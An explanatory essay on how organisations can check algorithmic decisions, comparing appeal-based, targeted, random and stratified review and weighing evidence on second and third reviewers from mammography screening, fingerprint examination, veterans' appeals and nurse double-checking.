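Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose that human experts review algorithmic decisions only on appeal. They write mainly about medicine, including the allocation of donated organs. The algorithm would decide every case, and an expert would review only those that a patient, relative or doctor challenged. This would save scarce expertise. They also argue that people who take part in the initial decision often make it worse, because they are less consistent than algorithms and may give weight to biased information.

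Their best argument is that the algorithm may lack relevant facts. An algorithm that ranks kidney patients may rightly use the distance between donor and recipient, but an expert might make an exception for a patient in Hawaii because it is so far from the mainland. Psychologists call such a fact a broken-leg cue, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a professor will go to the cinema when the professor has just broken a leg. Similarly, the woman who applied for the loan knows why her relative paid money into her account, but an officer who only reads her file may not. Officers might therefore notice more than 70% of the errors in requested reviews.

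Cohen and colleagues take their design options from the courts. Reviewers could defer to the algorithm on narrow questions of accuracy, such as whether a spot on an X-ray needs another look, and decide afresh when the complaint is about fairness. A central team could consider similar appeals together, since some faults show up only across many cases. To limit numbers, an organisation could charge a fee or let reviewers choose which appeals to hear. Because only well-resourced people might then appeal, Cohen and colleagues also suggest free assistants, modelled on public defenders, or a payment to people who win. Letting reviewers turn appeals away would not fit mandates such as the UK's, which give people a right to human intervention. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing appeal-stage review with other arrangements.

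The main weakness of relying on appeals is that a wrong decision reaches a reviewer only if someone notices it, wants to complain and can manage the procedure. Hardly anyone appeals against a benefit granted by mistake. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) gives further reasons why appealed decisions are not representative of all an agency's decisions. People appeal the cases they are most likely to win. Many have no lawyer or cannot afford to appeal, and detention affects whether an immigrant appeals, however flawed the order. Appeals can also take years, so an agency learns from them about decisions it made long ago. In one study of veterans' cases that the paper cites, errors were about as common in the cases nobody appealed as in all cases.

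They wrote their draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure. The recommendation that followed, ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), warns agencies not to rely solely on appeal decisions to assess quality.

The share of appeals that succeed is a particularly poor guide to the error rate. In the example, 400 of the 1,360 requests (29%) concern a wrong refusal, although only 4% of all refusals are wrong. Suppose the agency made its request form harder to find, and one in 20 wrongly refused claimants applied instead of one in ten. If correctly refused claimants applied as often as before, the share of appeals that succeed would fall to 17%, although the algorithm's error rate would be the same.

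A change in the results of appeals is still worth investigating. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) counted about 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in fiscal year 2021 and 329,000 in 2026. Over those years, the VA expanded its use of a tool that gathers and summarises veterans' records. An official told Congress in April 2026 that accuracy was rising, and the department denies that the tool causes errors. The count comes from appeal outcomes, so more appeals could explain part of the increase. But reviewers also sent back a growing share of decisions, which is harder to explain by the number of appeals. Random samples of decisions from before and after the tool's expansion, judged by the same standard, would be better evidence than either side has offered.

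Appeal procedures may also be badly suited to algorithmic errors. According to *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), existing procedures are meant for human errors and biases, and few contributors to the debate it analysed had asked whether these procedures would work for algorithms. An officer who hears one appeal at a time could correct the woman's refusal without noticing that the algorithm treats every loan from a relative as earnings.

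### Review by outcome: US Social Security

An agency can avoid depending on complaints by reviewing all, or a large share, of the decisions with a particular outcome. California's rule on medical necessity requires a clinician to review every denial of care. The US disability benefits system checks approvals instead. State agencies decide the claims, and federal law requires the Social Security Administration to check at least half of the favourable decisions before payment begins.

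The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* for fiscal year 2024 shows that reviewers examined 354,496 of 691,173 new awards (51.3%), along with 3,675 decisions to let existing recipients keep their benefits. They returned about 14,700 cases, or 4.1%, to the state agencies for correction. The administration estimates that about 5,700 of these will end in a reversal, which is 1.6% of the cases reviewed. It expects claimants to win back about 2,500 of those on appeal, leaving 3,200 lasting reversals.

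The reviews cost about $60 million, or $74 million including the appeals that followed. The administration estimates that they will save federal programmes $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes, or about $12 for every dollar spent, including appeals. Each lasting reversal therefore costs about $23,000 and saves about $290,000. The return was much higher for Social Security's insurance benefits ($14 per dollar) than for Supplemental Security Income, which goes to people with little money ($3.30 per dollar).

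These reviewers read a targeted half of the awards. The U.S. Code requires the administration to select, as far as feasible, the decisions "most likely to be incorrect". According to a Social Security Administration manual (2025), a predictive model draws a random sample from that group. Decades earlier, *Social Security* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, found that reviews in 1988 had saved $69 million but corrected only about 10.5% of the wrong awards. Better targeting would have saved another $32 million.

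Because the model is more likely to select doubtful cases, the 4.1% return rate probably overstates how common errors are among all awards. The administration reports 98.3% accuracy for favourable insurance decisions, which it describes as the share in which reviewers found no deficiency, yet reviewers returned 4.4% of the insurance awards as deficient. The 98.3% matches the share of decisions whose outcome did not change, so it doesn't count deficiencies that left the result the same.

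Reviewing only awards cannot help a disabled person whom a state agency has wrongly refused, and who has to appeal instead. Every reversal takes a benefit away from someone, and the savings estimate leaves out people who should have been paid and weren't. Some of the 3,200 lasting reversals may also be mistakes that the claimants were too ill or too discouraged to fight. The administration has other quality reviews, but the 50% requirement covers only awards.

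One-sided checking may also put pressure on the people who make the original decisions. Ho and colleagues note that in 1984 a federal court criticised an earlier Social Security review programme for its "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates" and suggested that the agency was using the programme to reduce awards. When an algorithm makes the decisions, its developers might feel this pressure instead if the only errors they heard about were payments that should have been refused.

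The housing agency's officers have the opposite problem, because they read only refusals and so miss wrongful approvals. After a few years, the agency could easily conclude that its algorithm errs only by being too strict, and loosen it.

### Review by predicted risk or uncertainty

To send officers to the cases most likely to contain errors, the agency could train a model on errors that earlier reviewers found. Better Government Lab's *SNAP QC Data Workshop Summary* (2026) describes such work on SNAP, the US food aid programme. Most participants cared more about precision (the share of flagged cases that contain an error) than about recall (the share of all errors that the model flags), because reviewers had limited time. The housing agency's model has a precision of 20% and a recall of 50%. Some participants instead tried to prevent as many dollars of error as possible per hour of review.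 This suits an agency worried about its budget, but it would send reviewers to the largest payments, and a smaller benefit can matter more to the person who depends on it.

One in five of the high-risk refusals that officers read would contain an error, instead of one in 25. People tend to overlook rare targets, so officers might well notice more than 70% of errors when they are this common, and 1,400 corrections could be an underestimate.

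But the other 2,000 wrong refusals are among the 90,000 files that nobody opens. ACUS warns that targeted selection may help an agency study known problems while missing others. This can get worse over time if the agency trains its next model only on the errors that officers found in high-risk files, because the model will get better at finding those kinds of error but not others.

An agency without a record of past errors could use the algorithm's own uncertainty. Many algorithms calculate a probability *p* for the outcome they predict. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, convert it into a measure called entropy:

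*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 when the algorithm is certain, 0.47 when *p* is 90%, and 1, its maximum, when *p* is 50%. The organisation sets a threshold and treats every case with entropy above it as uncertain.

Reviewing only the decisions the algorithm is uncertain about cannot find mistakes made with high confidence. Because the woman's two deposits are clearly visible, the algorithm might assign a 98% probability that she is ineligible. The entropy would be only 0.14, so her file would never reach an officer.

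Predictions are also often less certain for some groups than for others. In consumer credit, people from groups that lenders have long turned away may have thin or incomplete records, which makes a model's predictions about them less certain. Sargeant and colleagues point out that a seemingly neutral uncertainty threshold will then send these applicants to manual review more often. They wait longer than other applicants, and their outcomes depend more on which loan officer they get. This could be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010.

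Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of handling an uncertain prediction. An organisation can withhold it, so that the officer decides without help, or show it with a yellow warning flag. They consider the flag easier to defend in law because the officer still has the prediction, but they are unsure whether it leads to better decisions. Their credit example uses a hypothetical model, so it shows how the harm could arise but not how often it does.

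In the housing example, suppose that recent arrivals in the country receive 10% of the refusals but account for 30% of the 10,000 flagged files because their bank histories are short. Officers would read 30% of their refusals and 8% of everyone else's. Whether that harms recent arrivals depends on what the agency holds back during the review. If it holds back only the refusal, they benefit, because officers correct more of the mistakes made about them. If it also holds back doubtful payments, they will wait for money that other people receive at once.

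The reverse problem is harder to notice. A model is well calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a 90% probability, 90% turn out as predicted. It can meet that standard overall and still be overconfident about one group. Many of its mistakes about that group will then fall below the threshold, so no officer will see them. Ho and colleagues advise agencies to check how any selection method affects different groups of claimants. They add that human decision-makers may take less care over cases they don't expect anyone to check.

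### Random samples and how large they should be

In random sample review, every refusal has the same chance of selection. Officers can therefore find errors that nobody complained about and no model predicted, and the agency can generalize the results to all its refusals. Ho and colleagues say that patterns in the sample also help to distinguish occasional mistakes from systematic faults. They recall that the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued in the 1970s that an agency is under less pressure to repair the system that produces errors if it corrects every case individually.

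ACUS is concerned that random sampling may lead reviewers to spend too much time on cases with nothing wrong. In the example, 96 out of 100 files fit that description. Random samples also often miss rare faults. If a fault affects only ten refusals a year, a random 10% sample will include none of them in about one year out of three, and a random sample of 400 will almost always miss all ten.

How many cases an agency needs depends on how precisely it wants to know the error rate. If *p* is the true rate, *n* is the number of cases and the reviewers make no mistakes, the margin of error is about

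1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

In about 95 of 100 samples, the true rate will lie within that distance of the sample's result. The table assumes that the true rate and the sample's result are both 4%.

| Random cases | Hours | Margin either way | Wrong refusals a year, as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 133 | 1.9 points | 2,100 to 5,900 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 1.0 point | 3,000 to 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 1,667 | 0.5 points | 3,500 to 4,500 |

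Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. The total number of decisions hardly affects the margin, provided that the sample is a small part of that total. A sample of 400 cases gives almost the same margin for a million refusals as for 100,000. A law that required agencies to sample a fixed percentage would therefore work badly. One per cent is 1,000 cases for the housing agency, but only five for an agency that refuses 500 claims.

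Real reviewers make mistakes, and the agency would have to correct for them. If 4% of the refusals in a random sample were wrong, the officers in the example would object to 5.7% of the sample.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 cases without an error, the agency can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of its refusals are wrong. That could still mean as many as 1,000 wrong refusals a year. A manager who finds no errors in 20 files has learned very little, because this would happen 44% of the time even if the error rate were 4%.

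### Stratified samples, and when to enlarge them

A simple random sample gives little information about small groups of cases. Of 1,000 refusals drawn at random, only about 100 would come from the high-risk tenth, and the estimate of its 20% error rate would have a margin of error of eight points. In stratified random sampling, the agency divides the refusals into groups and draws a random sample from each, taking more from the groups it is concerned about. If it takes 500 from the high-risk tenth and 500 from the rest, the margin for the high-risk tenth falls to 3.5 points, while the margin for all refusals together stays at 1.2 points.

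The agency then has to weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all refusals. Perfect reviewers would find about 111 errors in those 1,000 files, or 11%, but half of the files came from a tenth of the refusals. The error rate across all refusals is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2.2%, or about 4%.

The groups could reflect the reason for refusal, the type of income or how uncertain the algorithm was. Social Security's Appeals Council, for instance, stratifies by issues and facts but not by judge or office. ACUS warns that stratified sampling may systematically miss some types of problem. The risk is greatest when an agency samples so many files from groups with known problems that it samples few from the others, so each group should have a minimum number of files reviewed.

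A sample should also grow when there are signs of trouble. The housing agency could read 400 random refusals a month, which would give a margin of error of two percentage points for each month and about half a point for the year. If 4% of refusals are still wrong, it should expect to find about 16 errors a month, and chance will produce 25 or more in only about 2% of months. The agency could therefore decide in advance to do several hundred extra reviews if it finds 25 or more errors in a month.

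An update to the algorithm, a new source of data or a change in the law justifies a larger sample, even before any bad result appears. Earlier samples were drawn under different conditions. Appeals can also show where more review is needed. Ho and colleagues suggest looking for issues or fact patterns that produce an unusual share of appeals and remands (cases that a higher body sends back). For example, several successful appeals about loans from relatives would be a good reason to read a few hundred refusals that involve bank deposits.

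### The Veterans' Appeals experiment

An accurate sample doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, a tribunal within the VA, hears appeals about disability compensation and other benefits. For years, a team of full-time staff attorneys checked a random 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum so that the judge could correct the draft. The programme's stated aims were to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of cases that the court above the Board sent back.

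The attorneys reviewed a random selection of drafts, so the reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have been alike in every other respect. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used this natural experiment to analyse nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court remanded their cases. With so many cases, chance is unlikely to explain the null result.

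Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because the attorneys' findings also determined the Board's accuracy rate, so recording more errors made the Board look worse. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), the Board reported an accuracy rate of 91% to 95% to Congress and the public for over a decade, and counted errors very leniently. Two of the researchers report in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the attorneys identified defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court reversed or remanded three-quarters of them.

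Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, so that last figure does not mean that three-quarters of the approved decisions were wrong. The VA cannot appeal to the court, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Board of Veterans’ Appeals* (2026) explains, so the court never hears cases about benefits that the Board granted by mistake. This problem affects the experiment's main result less, because that result compares two groups with the same rights of appeal. But if judges took more care with all their drafts because any of them might be checked, reviewed and unreviewed decisions would improve equally, and the comparison would not detect the improvement.

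Later GAO findings suggest that the flaws persisted. Curda (2023) testified in *VA Disability Benefits* that the Board was sampling about 137 cases a month under its old appeals procedure and 164 under its new one. It sampled more of the new cases because their estimated accuracy was lower. The Board calculated that these samples gave a margin of error of five percentage points for each month and about 1.5 points for the year. In fiscal year 2022, the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 new-procedure drafts (8.1%). From this, the GAO estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's 23,529 decisions may have contained an error.

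The samples were large enough, but the Board used them poorly. The attorneys looked only for errors that the Board considered "undebatable". Judges could ignore the attorneys' memoranda, and nobody tracked whether the judges made the corrections. One official calculated each year's accuracy rate, and nobody checked the result. The Board had also lost the original data for two of the four years that the GAO examined. The court fully or partly remanded over 80% of the cases that veterans appealed, yet the Board had not analysed why. In its reply, which Curda appended to the testimony, the Board objected that most remands come from agreements between the parties and often have nothing to do with the quality of the decision. It added that claimants leave over 92% of its decisions unappealed.

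The Board has since acted on two of the GAO's four recommendations, according to updates up to July 2025 in GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). It has written procedures for calculating the rate, with a second official to certify the figures, and it records whether judges say they will correct the errors. Officials report that most do. The Board still had no complete plan for studying the causes of errors and remands. It also rejected a proposal to study whether its judges decide consistently, saying this could interfere with their independence.

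The housing agency could repeat the Board's mistake if it rewarded managers for a low error rate and let them decide what counts as an error. A separate unit should count the errors, and someone should check that each wrongly refused claimant was paid.

### Dividing 10,000 reviews

ACUS recommends combining several methods as resources allow. The housing agency could spend 9,000 of its 10,000 reviews on high-risk refusals and draw the other 1,000 at random from all the remaining files. If errors are spread evenly among the high-risk refusals, officers would correct about 1,260 errors in that group and 17 in the random sample, compared with 1,400 if they read only high-risk files. The agency would make about 120 fewer corrections, but it would learn the error rate among the refusals its model considers safe to within about one percentage point. That rate should be about 2.4%. If it were 5%,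 about 4,500 people outside the high-risk group would be wrongly refused each year, twice as many as the agency had assumed, and the agency would need a better model or more officers.

Reviews requested by claimants would take about another 450 hours, and the agency can't drop them to stay within its budget if the law gives people a right to a review. A random sample of 300 approvals would also be worth reviewing. This would take 100 hours if approvals take as long to review as refusals, and it would provide the agency's only evidence of how often the algorithm wrongly approves claims.

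## What does a second or third reviewer add?

So far, one officer has read each file the housing agency reviews. The agency could instead have two or three officers read the same file, so that one might notice what another misses. Laux offers six principles to help institutions plan for fallible overseers, one of which is to make decisions collectively. How much extra readers help depends mainly on whether they miss the same errors.

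### Reviewers who err independently

In an independent review, the reviewer has not seen the other reviewer's conclusion. The simplest calculation needs something stricter, statistical independence, which means that one officer's failure to notice an error tells us nothing about whether another officer will notice it. If each officer notices an error with probability *p*, each misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* officers miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one of them notices it is therefore

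1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* at 70%, the formula gives 91% for two officers and 97.3% for three. The table uses it for full review of the 100,000 refusals, and uses the same reasoning for the 3% of correct refusals that each officer objects to.

| Officers per file | Hours a year | Wrong refusals that at least one notices | Correct refusals to which at least one objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,300 | 2,800 | 2,880 |
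| 2 | 66,700 | 3,640 | 5,674 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 3,892 | 8,383 |

The second officer adds 840 corrections, at about 40 hours of work per correction, compared with 12 for the first officer. A third adds only 252, at about 132 hours each. Each additional officer has fewer errors left to find but almost as many correct refusals to object to by mistake. The second officer adds more than three false objections for each extra correction, and the third adds more than ten. If the agency paid every claim whose refusal any officer objected to, it would end the year with about 6,000 wrong outcomes with two officers, compared with 4,080 with one. A different rule for cases where officers disagree could reduce wrong payments, but it could not correct errors that no officer noticed.

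### Reviewers who miss the same errors

Officers at the same agency probably find the same files difficult. Correlation measures how far their misses coincide. It is 0 if the misses are statistically independent and 1 if both officers miss exactly the same errors. With a correlation of *r*, two equally good officers both miss an error with probability

(1 − *p*)² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

If the correlation between the two officers' misses is 0.5, the chance that both miss a wrong refusal is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. Together they then notice 3,220 wrong refusals, instead of the 3,640 they would notice if their misses were independent. The second officer catches only 35% of the 1,200 errors that the first one missed, and each extra correction takes about 79 hours.

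Such a correlation could easily arise. Suppose all the officers took the same course, which taught them to treat repeated deposits from one person as earnings, so none of them would notice 706 of the 4,000 wrong refusals. Each officer notices 85% of the other 3,294. One officer still notices 2,800 errors and two notice 3,220, but a third adds only 63, and even 100 officers could not find more than 3,294. If the woman's refusal is among the 706, adding more officers from the same office won't help her.

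The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, is a well-known argument for using many judges. It concerns a majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. If all voters have the same better-than-even chance of being right and err independently, larger (odd-numbered) groups are more likely to reach the correct answer, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. If three officers each notice 70% of wrong refusals, a majority of them would object to 78.4% of those refusals. With five officers, the figure would be 83.7%. A majority of three would also object to only about 254 of the 96,000 correct refusals, compared with 2,880 for one officer.

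If each reviewer is right less than half the time, adding reviewers to a majority vote makes the result worse. The online workers whom Beck and colleagues tested caught 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the rules to detect. A majority vote among three people with that success rate would catch 23%, and a vote among five would catch 18%. An average accuracy of 70% across all files can hide a group of files on which reviewers are usually wrong.

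Independence is also hard to achieve in an office. Shared training gives officers the same wrong beliefs, as with the 706 refusals. They read the same file, so if the relative's letter about the loan never reached it, none of them will see the letter. They all see the algorithm's conclusion, "undeclared earnings", and automation bias can draw them towards the same mistake. A vote of five to none may therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks, because the votes partly reflect the same source of error.

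### What second readers find in practice

Breast screening provides some of the best measurements of double checking. European guidelines have long recommended two readers for every mammogram, and cancers that appear later reveal many of the errors that both readers made. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch screenings from 2013 to 2015. Two of 13 radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's opinion, and the programme called the woman back for tests if either radiologist wanted it.

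The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers another 82, an increase of 13%. False alarms rose by 23%, from 2,312 to 2,842. Six more cancers were found because the staff who took the images raised concerns, and doctors diagnosed another 162 between screenings. The first readers therefore found 71% of the 866 known cancers, and the first and second readers together found 81%. These percentages nearly match those for one and two housing officers with a correlation of 0.5. If the second readers had been equally skilled and statistically independent, they would have found about 178 of the cancers that the first readers missed, instead of 82.

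The true correlation for visible cancers may be lower than 0.5, because some of the 162 probably grew after the screening, so no reader could have seen them. The extra invasive cancers were also somewhat more often low grade than the other invasive ones, and Coolen and colleagues note that some small, slow cancers would never have harmed the patient. A second housing officer might likewise find mostly borderline cases, and you could not tell this from a count of corrections.

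Fingerprint examiners seem to share fewer of their misses. They compare a mark from a crime scene with a known person's print and decide whether the two match. For *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 examiners after about seven months without telling them that they had seen the prints before. In 226 of the retested comparisons, the examiner had wrongly ruled out a true match the first time. The examiners avoided repeating 69.9% of these mistakes. From other examiners' answers to the original test, Ulery and colleagues estimated that a different examiner who did not know the first conclusion would have avoided 81%.

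This second examiner would repeat 19% of the first one's mistakes, whereas the overall rate of wrongly ruling out matches was 8.8%. The correlation between their mistakes is therefore only a little over 0.1. On the retest, however, the examiners correctly declared a match in only 47 of the 226 comparisons. They more often avoided the mistake by calling the evidence inconclusive.

Much of the advantage of using a different examiner came from differences in skill. Examiners with high error rates made a disproportionate share of the mistakes, so a randomly chosen colleague was likely to be more accurate than the examiner who had made the mistake. A benefits agency might gain some of this advantage more cheaply by finding and retraining its weakest officers.

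By contrast, only one examiner made each of the six false matches on the original test. The retest included four of the six, and the examiners repeated none. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that a second opinion may be better at catching false objections than at finding errors that are hard for everyone to see.

Face comparison allows a more direct test of whether adding a second person works better than having the same person look again. In Carragher and Hancock's *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2026), 113 online participants judged whether each of 80 pairs of photographs showed the same person. They judged every pair three times in one session, using a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", and the researchers averaged the answers.

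| Judgements averaged | Correct, same person each time | Correct, different people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 84.9% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

A second person added about three percentage points, while a second look by the same person added only one. The participants never spoke to each other, so the benefit came from combining their answers. Carragher and Hancock cite earlier work in which pairs who worked together made gains of similar size. In a second experiment, 83 people took the test once a week for three weeks, and the longer gap between tests brought no clear extra benefit.

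In the face experiment, the third person added slightly more than the second, although the formula for independent reviewers predicts a smaller gain from each added reviewer. The formula counts an error as caught if any reviewer notices it, while the experiment scored the group's overall answer and settled exact ties at random. Half of the face pairs showed different people, so participants did not see the long runs of correct decisions that a housing officer sees.

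### Seeing the first conclusion

The Dutch radiologists did not see each other's opinions. In many offices, however, the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's notes and initials in the file. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements among 1.1 million women at 43 English screening centres. When the first reader wanted to call back a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed in an estimated 74.7% of cases if they could see that opinion and 69.8% if they could not.

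When the first reader saw no reason for concern, the second reader called the woman back about 2.3% of the time in both arrangements. This may be because only an objection directs attention to something specific. If the same were true of housing claims, a second officer who could see the first officer's notes would confirm more false objections but would not miss more errors.

In a less reassuring Dutch comparison that Cooper and colleagues cite, programmes found 83% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first opinion and 76% when they could, although hiding it also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. The English study found no clear difference in cancer detection, but it compared centres that chose their own arrangements. First readers called back fewer women at the centres that hid their opinions, even though first readers see no earlier opinion. Some of the difference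 between the English centres may therefore reflect their habits.

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 Scottish screenings in which the second reader could choose to look at the first opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did, and less often with those who had less. De Vries and colleagues found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but many pairs had read too few cases for a reliable comparison. They also could not tell which second readers had looked at the first opinion.

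An agency that lets the second officer see the first officer's notes has a reason to have the junior officer review the case first, because a junior officer who goes after a supervisor may hesitate to disagree. It would be safer still for both officers to record their conclusions before seeing each other's. The agency would then have to hide the first officer's notes as well as the conclusion, because a note such as "checked deposits, no evidence of loan" reveals the conclusion.

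Forensic laboratories have the same difficulty when a colleague verifies an examiner's finding. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes an examiner who made a false match on a proficiency test and reported that a qualified colleague, who had known the examiner's answer, had confirmed it. The paper also cites the only empirical study of verification in firearms examination, in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the verifier did not know the first examiner's conclusion. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had the higher professional status.

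Some of the additional objections could have been wrong, so more disagreement does not necessarily mean more accuracy. But an agency that counts each signature as a separate confirmation will be overconfident if the second officer mostly followed the first.

### When each reviewer relies on the other

The first officer may also take less care, knowing that a second will read the file. If the second assumes the first has checked it thoroughly, neither may examine the bank records properly. Hospitals have a lot of experience with this problem because many require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient.

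The evidence that double checking prevents medication errors is weak. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. At that rate, about 1,160 double checks prevent one error, and the original researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically. According to the paper, double checking also spreads responsibility between the nurses and adds to their workload.

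Another comparison, in an Australian hospital, was too small to be informative. According to *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*, staff reported four administration errors during seven months of single checking and five during the same months of the previous year, when two nurses checked. Staff reports can also miss errors that the nurses did not recognise.

A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to fewer errors than single checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* summarises this conclusion and explains that most comparative studies had not defined independent double checking or measured whether nurses did it. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* cites the same review as showing that double checking, as nurses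 practise it, is ineffective. That claim is too strong, because studies that did not record whether the second nurse checked independently cannot show that independent checking fails.

In practice, nurses often don't double-check independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a recent systematic review, describes checks that range from independent verification to "primed" confirmation, in which one nurse's answer prompts the other's. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague make checking harder, and some nurses see little risk or little need for it. A form with two signatures may therefore mean that the second nurse redid the calculation, or only that they quickly agreed with the first.

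In the housing example, two officers who rely on each other could do worse than one careful officer. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair finds fewer errors than one officer who notices 70% of them when each member's own detection rate falls below about 58%. If their misses are independent, the threshold is about 45%. Nobody knows how far reliance would lower detection rates in a benefits agency. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their results, because the radiologists might have read differently without a second reader as a safety net.

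### Using software for the second reading

A machine might add more than another person if it makes different mistakes. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this on 45,602 past screenings from two London centres by replacing the second human reader with software from Google. One person and the software initially flagged 65.4% of the cancers found at the original screening or in the following 39 months, compared with 55.7% for two people. The person and software also flagged more healthy women, 11.8% against 8.7%.

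Most of the advantage disappeared when pairs of human readers settled the disputed cases. The final detection rates were 49.2% with the software and 48.0% without it, and false alarms were about equally common. The human pairs rejected 93 of the software's correct warnings along with many false ones. Some of those rejections were understandable, because the software had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases with a known tumour location. Replacing the second reader halved the number of ordinary human readings for these women but sent 53% more cases to arbitration. An agency's savings would likewise depend on how long its officers took to settle disagreements with the software.

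*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* also found that people and software detect overlapping but different sets of cancers. A person paired with software found more cancers overall than two people did, but missed 40 that the two people had found. A second model might help the housing agency in the same way, but only if it differed enough from the first. If both were trained on the same past refusals, they might make the same mistake about loans.

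Software can also choose which cases get a second reviewer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. The software sent low- and medium-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and it helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were not called back.

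*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, reports that the trial reduced reading work by 44.2%. Programmes can therefore do better than giving every case two readers. However, the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from assigning the second reader selectively, because the software also helped the readers.

The housing agency could similarly use its risk model to choose which files get a second reading. The highest-risk tenth of refusals contains 2,000 errors. A second reading of those 10,000 files would add 420 corrections if the officers erred independently, at about eight hours per correction. At a correlation of 0.5, it would add 210, at about 16 hours per correction. A first reading of all the other files would take more time, 21 hours per correction, because errors are much rarer there. An agency that cannot review every refusal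 might therefore reasonably give its riskiest files a second reading before it reviews its safest ones, as long as it also reviews a random sample of the safe files.

Reviewers' answers can also show where another opinion would be useful. In 2020, Facebook described a system called CLARA that estimates each reviewer's reliability and requests further reviews only when confidence in a decision is too low. The company found that CLARA needed up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting. It also found that reviewers' mistakes are often correlated on difficult tasks, which CLARA did not yet fully account for. If two loan officers confidently made the same mistake, such a system would not request a third review.

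Most of the evidence on third readers comes from adding software to two people. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that found this combination better than conventional double reading. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study, software flagged 1,345 additional cases for another human review. Readers called back 55 of the women, and 11 of them had cancer. That is 122 extra reviews per cancer found, but about nine in ten of these reviews took no longer than a routine reading, which takes about a minute. If a housing officer spent 20 minutes on each file, 122 extra reviews would take about 41 hours.

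A much larger British trial should clarify whether software can replace or direct the second reader under normal conditions. Its registration, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (ISRCTN, 2025), describes a plan to include 660,000 women and compare both uses of software with two human readers. Enrolment is due to continue until November 2028.

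### A second reviewer or twice the time?

Doubling one officer's time takes as many hours as adding a second officer. In the invented figures for hurried review, one officer notices 50% of wrong refusals in 10 minutes and 70% in 20 minutes. Two officers with 10 minutes each would notice 75% if they erred independently, which is 200 more errors a year than one officer with 20 minutes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would notice only 62.5%, 300 fewer than the single officer. At a correlation of 0.2, the two arrangements would catch the same number. If every objection counts, the pair also makes almost twice as many false objections.

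The correlation would be below the break-even point in the fingerprint results and above it in the Dutch mammography results, so neither arrangement is better in every field. That point also depends on how quickly detection improves with time, which an agency would have to measure for itself.

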